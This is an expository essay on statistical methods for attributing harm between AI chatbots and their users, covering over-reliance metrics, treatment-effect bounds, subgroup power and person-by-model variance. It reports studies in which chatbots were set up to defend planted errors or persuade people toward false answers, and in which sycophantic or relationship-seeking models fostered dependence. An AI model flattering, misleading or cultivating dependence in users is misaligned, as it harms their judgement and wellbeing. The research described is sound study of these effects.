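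How careless users are depends partly on their circumstances. Shaw and Nave's 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI answers 73% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in one of the experiments, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Separating the causes of harm helps a company decide what to change, but changing the system may still help when the cause lies with the user.

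### Multiplying errors by reliance

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combine a model factor and a user factor in one number. They first prompted three models to answer exam-style questions with phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. The *overconfidence rate* is the share of strongly worded answers, such as those beginning "I am 100% sure", that were wrong. They then showed bilingual people the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Multiplying the overconfidence rate by the share of confident openings that people relied on gives the *over-reliance risk*. The results for GPT-4o were:

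| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident openings relied on | Over-reliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| French | 15.97% | 54.54% | 8.71% |
| German | 15.42% | 61.90% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |

The risk is the product of how often the model is confidently wrong and how often people rely on its confident answers, so it would be zero if either were zero. Removing either the confident errors or the reliance would remove all of the 7.47% risk in English. Each therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two fractions add up to 200%.

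How much of the gap between two scores each factor explains again depends on which factor changes first. The risk is 4.25 percentage points higher in Japanese than in English. The model's errors account for 56% of that gap if they change first, and 67% if reliance changes first.

The measure also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often when the wording is equally confident. The participants saw only the opening words, so they could not notice when an answer looked wrong. Rathi and colleagues also used a single reliance rate per language for all three models, so their calculation cannot show whether people are warier of one model than of another. In English, the small model Llama-3.1-8B has a risk of 25.20%, more than three times that of GPT-4o, entirely because it makes more confident errors.

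The score also doesn't account for how often a model sounds confident. GPT-4o used strong wording in 53% of its German answers, which gives about 5.1 confident errors that participants relied on per 100 questions. In Japanese it hedged 59% of the time, so at most 41% of its answers were strongly worded, and the equivalent figure is at most 4.8. Japanese therefore has the highest risk per confident answer, but a lower risk per question than German if only confident errors count. Including hedged errors would raise both figures, and participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

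All three models date from 2024. Later studies have measured the model's side and the human side separately, and their results cannot simply be multiplied. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that newer models still overestimated which tasks they could solve, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident after seeing their own failures. Jones and colleagues tested people's reliance on GPT-5 in another experiment with feedback. When GPT-5 argued for a false answer in the last conversation, it persuaded people 63% of the time, compared with 33% for human advisers. GPT-5 had been instructed to persuade, so an ordinary mistake might be less convincing.

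### When over-reliance rises and harm falls

Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 tasks and its users accept half of the errors, so they make 10 bad decisions. A better model is wrong on only 5 of the tasks, but its users have stopped expecting mistakes and accept 90% of them, so they make 4.5 bad decisions on average. Over-reliance, measured as the share of errors accepted, has nearly doubled, but the harm has fallen by more than half.

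The attribution therefore depends on which outcome a researcher measures. One who reports the share of errors that users accept will conclude that users have become less careful and may recommend training them, while one who counts bad decisions will conclude that the model has improved. Both conclusions are correct. If users had continued to accept only half of the errors, the better model would have led to 2.5 bad decisions, so the drop in vigilance accounts for 2 of the remaining 4.5.

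Attributing those 2 to the users would ignore why they became less vigilant. A model's good record can make people accept its next error. In the experiment with feedback, students accepted a falsehood 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong.

A smaller improvement in the model can be cancelled out if users accept more of its errors. If the new model were wrong on 12 tasks instead of 5 and users accepted 90% of its errors, they would make 10.8 bad decisions, more than the 10 they made with the old model. A static test would correctly show 40% fewer errors, but a buyer would be wrong to infer less harm. If acceptance rose from 21% to 67%, as it did between the two groups of students, errors would have to fall by more than two thirds before harm fell. Those groups were extremes, however, and acceptance would probably change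 less between two ordinary models.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

Counting accepted errors also doesn't show whether people rely on AI too often or on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that the person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. They leave out cases of agreement because someone who already had the same answer hasn't necessarily relied on the AI. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right given the available information. A person over-relies if their level is higher than that.

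For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 24 of them. Always siding with the AI gives 24 correct answers, and always siding with oneself gives 16. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two scores the *rational baseline*. Suppose also that the available clues are good enough for an ideal decision-maker to tell whether the person or the AI is right on every question. That decision-maker would side with the AI exactly 24 times and get all 40 right, so the *rational benchmark* is 40.

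The real person sides with the AI on 30 questions, 20 where it is right and 10 where it is wrong. They also rightly keep their own answer on 6 questions, so they get 26 right, 14 short of the benchmark. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the AI 30 times would follow all 24 good recommendations and only 6 bad ones, and would get 34 right. So 6 of the 14 lost answers come from siding with the AI too often, which is the *reliance loss*, and the other 8 come from siding with it on the wrong questions, which is the *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 16, to make different experiments comparable.

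Another person might side with the AI exactly 24 times, 16 times when it is right and 8 times when it is wrong. This person doesn't over-rely by Guo and colleagues' definition, but they do no better than someone who always follows the AI. Telling them to trust AI less would not help them spot the 8 wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. People did side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise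 where the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

In another reanalysed experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that they would have done better by always following it. Advice to be more sceptical would probably have made their results worse.

A large discrimination loss is not necessarily the user's fault. The loss is measured against an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds in every case, which no real person does, and a system that presents good and bad answers in the same confident tone makes them harder to tell apart. Guo and colleagues' main estimates also assume the ideal decision-maker knew the patterns in the experimental data in advance, which can set the benchmark too high. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

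The framework works best when a person has an answer before consulting the AI, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues add that a conversation may have no single moment of acceptance, and that an answer can be partly right. For open-ended uses, they propose calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't achieve the desired outcome. This definition is easier to apply to advice about careers or relationships, but it doesn't distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. Someone who followed sound advice about a job interview and lost out to a stronger candidate would count as having over-relied.

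### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

Another approach is to watch people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot running on GPT-4. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and instructed it to defend them if challenged. They scored over-reliance by how far the errors affected people's final work, and recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste.

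They then had software group similar stretches of activity and looked for groups that went with high or low scores. Five patterns emerged:

- In trip planning, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People with low scores often began by reading the task page closely, before turning to the chatbot.
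- When ranking equipment, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low scores read its answer once and then worked independently.
- In the summaries, people with high scores scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. Those with low scores corrected individual words and sentences.
- Some people with high scores paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway. One reported that it had convinced them.

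The last pattern suggests that getting people to question an answer isn't enough if the chatbot is the only source they consult. But it appeared in only nine people on one task, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Liu and colleagues name several other explanations for what they saw. Difficult tasks and short deadlines make people process information superficially even without AI. Writing prompts and reading long replies takes effort, which may push people towards shortcuts regardless of how much they trust the model. A single fluent answer can anchor even a cautious reader. Users also differ in motivation, expertise and awareness that chatbots make things up. A person who quickly copies an answer may be over-relying, short of time or uninterested in the task.

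Liu and colleagues set the time limit so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish, and warned them that they might be paid less if they didn't use it and take the work seriously. Some of the copying may therefore have been a reasonable response to the rules. The trip-planning score also depends on what people asked, since someone who never asked about admission prices was less likely to end up with a false price.

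Everyone in the study used the same model, which had instructions to defend the same errors, so researchers could link differences in behaviour to the person or the task, but not to the model. They would have to give similar people different models to find out whether the fast copiers would be as careless with a chatbot that hedged or backed down when challenged.

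## When the same model affects users differently

A chatbot may have harmed some of its users even if a study of thousands of people finds that those given the chatbot were no worse off on average than those without it. For example, a chatbot that lifts the mood of four users by one point each and lowers a fifth user's mood by four points has an average effect of zero. When the size or direction of a treatment's effect differs from person to person, it is called a *heterogeneous treatment effect*. Whether a harm should be attributed to the model or to its combination with a certain kind of user depends on how much the effect varies, which is much harder to measure than the average.

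### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect on one person as the difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Let *Y*ᵢ(1) be 1 if user *i* would be well after a month with a chatbot and 0 if not, and let *Y*ᵢ(0) record the same thing for a month without it. These are the user's *potential outcomes*. Three kinds of effect follow from them, where E stands for an average over users:

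- The *individual effect* is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). It is 1 if the chatbot helps this user, −1 if it harms them and 0 if it makes no difference.
- The *average effect* is E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)], the share of all users who would be well with the chatbot minus the share who would be well without it.
- The *group effect* is E[*Y*(1) | *X* = *x*] − E[*Y*(0) | *X* = *x*], the same difference among users with a trait *x* that researchers recorded beforehand, such as being under 25.

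Random assignment lets researchers estimate the chatbot's average effect, both overall and within groups of users. People with the chatbot and people without it differ at the start only by chance, so the outcomes of the second group indicate how the first would have fared without it.

No trial can show how a chatbot affected one particular person, because nobody can both have and not have the chatbot during the same month. Giving each person a month with it and a month without it doesn't fully solve the problem, because their mood may change for other reasons and the chatbot may still affect them after they stop using it. The same problem arises in any single case of alleged harm. Doctors can judge the advice that Winters says he received, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it.

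### Harm behind an average of zero

Suppose that in a large trial, 90% of people who use a chatbot for a month are well at the end of it, and so are 90% of people who don't use one. Either of the populations below would produce that result.

| Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | None | 90% | 80% |
| Unwell | Unwell | None | 10% | 0% |
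| Unwell | Well | Helped | 0% | 10% |
| Well | Unwell | Harmed | 0% | 10% |

The chatbot makes no difference to anyone in the first population, while in the second it harms one user in ten and helps another one in ten. A larger trial would not distinguish the two populations, because both produce the same percentages.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what a trial can still establish about the share of people that a treatment harms. Let *p*₀ be the share of a group who are well without the chatbot and *p*₁ the share who are well with it. The share harmed in that group is then:

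- at least *p*₀ − *p*₁, or zero if that is negative
- at most *p*₀ or 1 − *p*₁, whichever is smaller.

The lower bound holds because if the share of well people falls by 20 points, at least 20% of the group must have gone from well to unwell. The upper bound holds because a harmed user must be well without the chatbot and unwell with it, so harmed users can't outnumber the people in either category. In the invented trial, the chatbot may therefore have harmed anywhere from 0% to 10% of users. Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range follows from the data alone.

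Information about users can narrow the range. For example, the researchers could have recorded before the trial which users were vulnerable, perhaps because of a history of depression.

| | Share of users | Well without | Well with | Group effect | Harmed, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20% | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 20% to 40% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 92.5% | 97.5% | +5 points | 0% to 2.5% |
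| All users | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 4% to 10% |

The bottom row combines the two groups, weighted by size. The vulnerable group is a fifth of the total, and at least a fifth of that group came to harm, so the lower bound is now 4%. The trial seemed compatible with a harmless chatbot before, but the same outcomes now rule that out.

The upper bound stays at 10% because, in both groups, everyone who was unwell with the chatbot could have been well without it. The bound would fall if some group contained many people who were unwell either way. For example, if 30% of a severely ill group were well without the chatbot and 40% were well with it, 60% would be unwell with it, but the chatbot could have harmed at most the 30% who were well without it.

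The bounds can also limit the probability that the chatbot harmed a particular user. Before the split, the chatbot might have harmed every user who ended up unwell after using it, or none of them. After the split, there is at least a 50% chance that an unwell vulnerable user would have been well without the chatbot, because 40% of the vulnerable group were unwell and the chatbot harmed at least 20% of the group. For an unwell user outside that group, the chance could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

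Withholding the chatbot from vulnerable users would raise the share of all users who are well from 90% to 94%. By Kallus's formula for the best policy, up to 6% of users, but possibly none, would still have done better with the opposite choice. For example, the chatbot might have helped some of the vulnerable users it was withheld from.

Researchers can calculate the exact share harmed only in unusual cases. Kallus shows that this requires everyone in almost every group that the change affects to have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. For example, people who never use chatbots can't become emotionally dependent on one, so use must have caused every case of dependence among users. A trial that compares two chatbots lacks this advantage, because people can become dependent on either.

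### Why findings about subgroups mislead

Splitting users into groups helps only if researchers know which trait matters. If they test 20 irrelevant traits and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they have a 64% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests are independent.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial in which one session with a chatbot designed to change people's beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress. None of six traits chosen in advance, including anxiety about relationships and time since the breakup, significantly changed the size of the effect, and neither did the severity of distress at the start. Unplanned analyses then suggested that the chatbot helped men more than women (*p* = .003) and younger people more than older ones (*p* = .044). Only the gender result would pass if the .05 threshold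 were divided by nine, to about .006, to correct for the nine tests. That result still needs to be tested in a new trial, because the correction should also cover any other traits that would have been reported had they looked promising.

Trials are also usually too small to have a good chance of detecting an interaction. This chance, for an effect of a given size, is called *statistical power*. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a trial of *N* people in which half get the treatment and each arm is split evenly between two groups. The main effect is the difference between two averages, each from *N*/2 people. The standard error of that difference, its typical error from chance, is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the spread of individual outcomes. The interaction effect compares four averages, each from *N*/4 people, so its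 standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large.

Gelman then assumes that the interaction effect is half the size of the main effect. It is therefore half as large and twice as uncertain, so it stands out from chance only a quarter as clearly. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, making up for a factor of 4 takes 4², or 16, times as many people. The factor depends heavily on the assumed size of the interaction:

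| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction effect | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |

A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for trials that test two treatments at once. When the main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 people and detecting one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

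A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it detects one, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance in so small a sample. A striking subgroup result from a modest trial is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the trial.

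Large reversals are easier to detect, unless the affected group is small. In the invented trial, the group effects were −20 and +5 points, an interaction of 25 points. A trial with about 530 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If vulnerable people made up 5% of users instead of 20%, the same chance would require about 2,000 participants, and if they made up 1%, about 10,000. A rare but serious vulnerability could easily go undetected in a trial that is large by the standards of this field.

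The research-methods blog Data Colada lists another common error, which is to infer an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in another. A reader could make this error with the results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. On questions without a correct answer, a chat with an ordinary model raised people's certainty by 0.127 standard deviations and a chat with a more sycophantic one raised it by 0.196, a significant difference (*p* = .001). On questions with a correct answer, the increases were 0.155 and 0.170, and the difference was not significant (*p* = .70). These results don't establish that sycophancy affects certainty only when there is no correct answer. The two differences are 0.069 and 0.015, so the interaction is 0.054. If we estimate the standard errors from the *p*-values and treat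 the two differences as independent, the interaction is only about 1.2 times its standard error. It would have to be about twice its standard error to be significant.

Low power makes negative findings unreliable too. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) tested AI-mediated dialogue meant to help people recognise bias. The dialogue's effects were broadly similar across participants with different backgrounds. However, only 12 of the 160 participants identified as disabled, so the study provides very weak evidence that disability made no difference. The only interaction found was with having a disabled family member, and it had a *p*-value of .049 among many tests.

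### Trials with little average effect on well-being

Several trials have tested whether chatbots affect loneliness and mental health, and the average effects were mostly close to zero. In one of the largest, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

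Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could only compare versions of the system. Two trials with other comparison groups also found no average benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers had 296 first-semester students do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

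*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But people who wanted social connection more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships.

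This suggests that user traits matter, although it doesn't show that Replika harmed people who longed for company. The measure of impact ignored direction, so someone who found the chatbot very helpful to their friendships scored the same as someone who found it very harmful. It also relied on people's own judgments of how the chatbot had affected them, so they had to guess how the three weeks would have gone without it. Because the researchers didn't assign people to see Replika as human, another trait could explain both that perception and the reported impact.

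Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how inclined a model was to seek a relationship with the user. They did this by adding a pattern of numbers to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The warmest of the five versions joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed feelings, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each a version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

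Relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in AI companionship in future. They had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). That rules out a large average harm, but not serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population and that reports of mental health crises point to worse outcomes for vulnerable users.

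They also tracked how each person's "liking" and "wanting" changed over the month. Liking meant how engaging and likeable the person found the model, and wanting meant how sad the person was when the week's conversations ended.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the second row, where people wanted the AI more while liking it less, as a sign that dependency was forming. They calculate a *number needed to harm* of 23, which means that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern.

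The additional person is a net figure. The published ratios imply that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking versions showed the pattern, against 21% of those with relationship-avoiding versions. By Kallus's bounds, the relationship-seeking versions could have caused the pattern in as few as 4% of people, or in as many as 25% if they also prevented it in others. Most people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking version might also have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one, so showing it doesn't mean that the model's warmth was responsible. The classification also treats slight and steep declines in liking the same, and nobody diagnosed an addiction.

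The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. This isn't evidence of an interaction between a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversation. When researchers divide people evenly among the four combinations, the difference between having both factors and having neither always equals the sum of the two main effects, however large the interaction is. Here each main effect is one in 23, or about 4.3 percentage points, and together they come to 8.7 points, close to the 9.1 points that one in 11 represents. Testing for an interaction would also require the rates for the other two combinations.

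### Results where user traits made little difference

Kirk and colleagues grouped participants into "sceptics" (44%) and "enthusiasts" (56%) based on their attitudes towards human-like AI before the trials. The main results did not change when they adjusted for this difference and for age, gender, education, income and other traits.

This supports the averages but is a weak test of whether users respond differently. Random assignment already spreads sceptics and enthusiasts evenly across the versions, so adjusting for attitude should barely change the averages even if the model affects only enthusiasts. Testing for that difference would require comparing the effect among sceptics with the effect among enthusiasts.

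Experiments on sycophantic AI provide better evidence that an effect can be widespread. In the first experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read descriptions of personal conflicts in which most human readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the human readers. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds.

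| Change due to sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The researchers then added demographic traits, personality and attitudes towards AI to the analysis, along with interactions between each trait and sycophancy. The estimated effect of sycophancy hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technologically naive people.

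That conclusion goes somewhat further than the analysis. The average effect can stay the same while individual effects vary, so the interaction estimates matter more than the stability of the main effect. Still, the experiments were large enough to make some kinds of variation unlikely. In the second experiment, after adjustment, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were right by 1.03 points (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). By Gelman's reasoning, a comparison between two equal halves of the participants would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.64 points, such as a rise of 1.35 in one half and 0.71 in the other. If sycophancy had affected only one half, that half's belief would have had to rise by about 2 points to produce the same average, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected the difference.

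Sycophancy probably affected both men and women, for example, and both the more trusting and the less trusting half of the participants. A small group could still have reacted very differently. When harm is this widespread, choosing a less sycophantic model would help most users without the developer needing to know who they were.

Outside an experiment, however, users partly choose how sycophantic their AI is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model over several weeks. The conversations made them feel good in the moment but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people in their lives. Given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. The harm may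 therefore fall mostly on people who like sycophantic AI, even if it would affect everyone equally.

### What users do with the same model

Some of the clearest differences between users come from behaviour that researchers observed rather than assigned. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more problematic use.

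Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The finding that trusting people were more dependent has a similar weakness. Without a trial that varies exposure to the chatbot, it can't show that the chatbot affected them more than it affected others. A trait can predict who ends up unwell without changing the treatment's effect on them. For example, age predicts who dies during a drug trial even if the drug does nothing.

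Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, studied 318 university students who took a short course in either Python, a programming language, or game theory. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT model while studying and doing an assignment. Everyone then took an exam without it. From the chat logs, the researchers sorted the students with access into five types:

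- Abstainers had access but didn't use it.
- Rote adopters copied the AI's answers with little thought.
- Active triers attempted a problem before asking for help.
- Verifiers questioned the AI's answers or checked them against their own reasoning.
- Error correctors found and fixed the AI's mistakes.

Abstainers did about as well on the exam as students without access to the AI, rote adopters gained little, and the other three types scored higher. In both courses, students who knew more beforehand were more likely to be one of those three types, and in the game theory course, so were students from higher-ranked universities. Yi and colleagues report that these better-prepared students also tended to benefit more from the AI.

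The same model may therefore help a student who argues with it and do nothing for one who copies from it. But the study randomized only access to the model, not how students used it. Comparing the active triers with the whole control group is misleading, because that group also includes students who would have copied, and students who try problems first may be better at exams anyway. Some types of student were also rare, with seven verifiers in game theory and five in Python.

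Yi and colleagues tried to explain the advantage of better-prepared students by their behaviour. Accounting for behaviour weakened the link between prior knowledge and exam scores by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. But this analysis compared only students with access to AI, and those who knew more would probably have scored higher without it too. Finding out who benefits requires comparing the gap between students with and without access across levels of preparation. The researchers also did this, but as an exploratory analysis, and the Python course had only 27 students without access to divide among the levels. A stronger test would randomly require some students to attempt each problem before asking the AI.

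### Person-specific effects of social media

Social media researchers faced the same difficulty earlier. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a study of adolescents' social media use and their well-being from moment to moment. Some adolescents felt better when they used social media more, others felt worse, and for others there was little or no connection. Li, Jiang and Liu also describe the Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model, a theory that personal characteristics, stage of development and social circumstances change how media affect someone.

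Unlike most chatbot trials, such studies measure the same person many times. Researchers can compare each adolescent's days of heavy use with their days of light use, instead of comparing lonely adolescents with others. They don't need to guess in advance which trait makes someone susceptible, and stable differences between people, such as family income, can't distort the comparison.

Even so, they find an association for each adolescent rather than an effect of social media on that adolescent. Someone who feels worse on days of heavy use may have turned to their phone because of a bad day at school. The associations would also vary by chance. With only a few measurements per person, some would be positive and others negative even if social media affected nobody.

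Li and colleagues suggest asking similar questions about AI, such as whether an assistant helps one user reflect while leading another to seek reassurance repeatedly. They warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but also that badly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings. Chatbots offer researchers an advantage because a company could randomly vary how warm or agreeable its system is from day to day for the same consenting user. That would address the problem of the bad day at school, although the effects of one day's conversation could still carry over into the next.

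## Measuring person-by-system interaction

To find out whether a chatbot is worse for some people than for others, researchers need to have several kinds of user try several systems. Psychologists developed most of the statistics for this long before chatbots existed, when they studied whether some teaching methods work worse for some pupils than for others.

In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) complained that psychologists had split into two camps. Experimenters compared treatments and dismissed differences between people as error, while correlational psychologists, such as the designers of aptitude tests, did the reverse. Cronbach wanted a united discipline that would also study whether the best treatment depends on the person. Research on AI is similarly divided, since benchmarks compare models without users, while many studies of over-reliance compare users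 of a single model.

Cronbach pointed out that a trait can predict outcomes well and still be useless for choosing a treatment. In the invented example, a questionnaire that identified trusting users would predict who comes to harm with models A and B. A clinic choosing between A and B could ignore the questionnaire, because A is safer for everyone. The clinic would need it to choose between A and C, because C is safer for trusting users and A is safer for careful ones.

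One of Cronbach's examples came from Vienna, where Wolfgang Böhm showed some children a film about a boy at the zoo and gave others the text of its soundtrack. On average, the two groups understood the story about equally well. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If comprehension varied equally in both groups, a child one standard deviation above average on the test would have done almost half a standard deviation better with the film, while a child equally far below average would have done better with the text.

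Such clear interactions proved hard to find. Cronbach and Richard Snow later published a major book on matching teaching to aptitude, but according to *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, it was full of null results. These null results are weak evidence that interactions don't exist, because trials are usually too small to detect them.

By 1975, Cronbach worried that an interaction between a teaching method and a pupil's ability might itself depend on the subject, the teacher or the school, with no obvious point at which to stop adding conditions. He also warned that generalisations decay as circumstances change. This problem is worse for chatbots, because a company may replace a model before researchers publish their results on it.

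Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt tried to measure how much interactions contribute to anxiety. Their questionnaire, the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness, asks people how strongly they would have reactions such as sweating in situations such as taking an exam. They divided the variation in the answers among persons, situations, types of reaction and the interactions between them, and concluded that anxiety depends heavily on how the person and the situation combine.

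*Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) examines how the questionnaire can have a reliability of 0.95, meaning that it ranks people very consistently, when persons account for only 5% of the variation in the answers. The article argues that the total used to calculate the 5% shouldn't include differences between situations and types of reaction. Nearly everyone finds some situations more frightening than others, which adds to the total variation without affecting who is more anxious than whom.

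A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose differences between people account for 5% of the variation, differences between questions that affect everyone equally for 55%, and everything else for 40%. Averaging a person's answers to 150 questions divides the 40% by 150, so the reliability is 5/(5 + 40/150), or about 0.95.

### Ranking models and judging one against a limit

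Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* to work out how many questions, raters or occasions a reliable score requires. In a test of chatbots, users take the place of questions. Suppose that researchers give every conversation a harm score. They can write it as:

harm score = overall average + model + user + model-by-user + error

The model term is how far a model's average harm lies above or below the overall average, and the user term is the same measure for a user. The model-by-user term is how much more or less harm consistently occurs when a particular user talks to a particular model, beyond what the other two terms predict. Error is whatever would change if the same pair had the same conversation again.

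Let *M*, *U*, *I* and *E* be the variances of these four terms, and suppose that they are 4, 4, 2 and 6. If every model talks once to each of the same *n* users, the reliability of the models' average scores is:

- for ranking the models, *M* / (*M* + (*I* + *E*)/*n*)
- for judging a model against a fixed limit, *M* / (*M* + (*U* + *I* + *E*)/*n*).

A set of unusually careful users makes every model look better by the same amount, so the user variance doesn't affect the ranking, but it could make a dangerous model pass when the models are compared with a limit.

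With one user, the ranking reliability is 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33. With twenty users, it is 4/(4 + 8/20), or 0.91, and the reliability for judging a model against a limit is 4/(4 + 12/20), or 0.87. The number of users matters more than the number of conversations, as shown in the last three rows of this table, which each use twenty conversations per model.

| Users and conversations per model | Reliability for ranking | Reliability against a limit |
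|---|---|---|
| 1 user, once | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 user, 20 times | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 5 users, 4 times each | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 20 users, once each | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Repeating a conversation with the same user averages out the error but not the user's peculiarities. The reliability of a ranking based on one user can't exceed 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, even with unlimited conversations. A static test that runs the same prompt a hundred times has the same problem if the prompt represents only one kind of person.

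The first formula doesn't apply to most trials with real people, because each participant talks to only one model. One model may happen to get more careful users than another, so user variance also affects the ranking. With twenty different people per model, the ranking reliability is 0.87 instead of 0.91.

A regulator's chance of judging a model correctly depends on how far the model is from the limit, so a reliability of 0.87 doesn't mean that the regulator will be right 87% of the time. With twenty users, a model's average has a standard error of √(12/20), or about 0.8 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a model has to score about 1.3 points below the limit before the regulator can be 95% confident that its true average is within it. Twenty users are therefore enough to confirm that a model is within the limit only when the model scores well below it.

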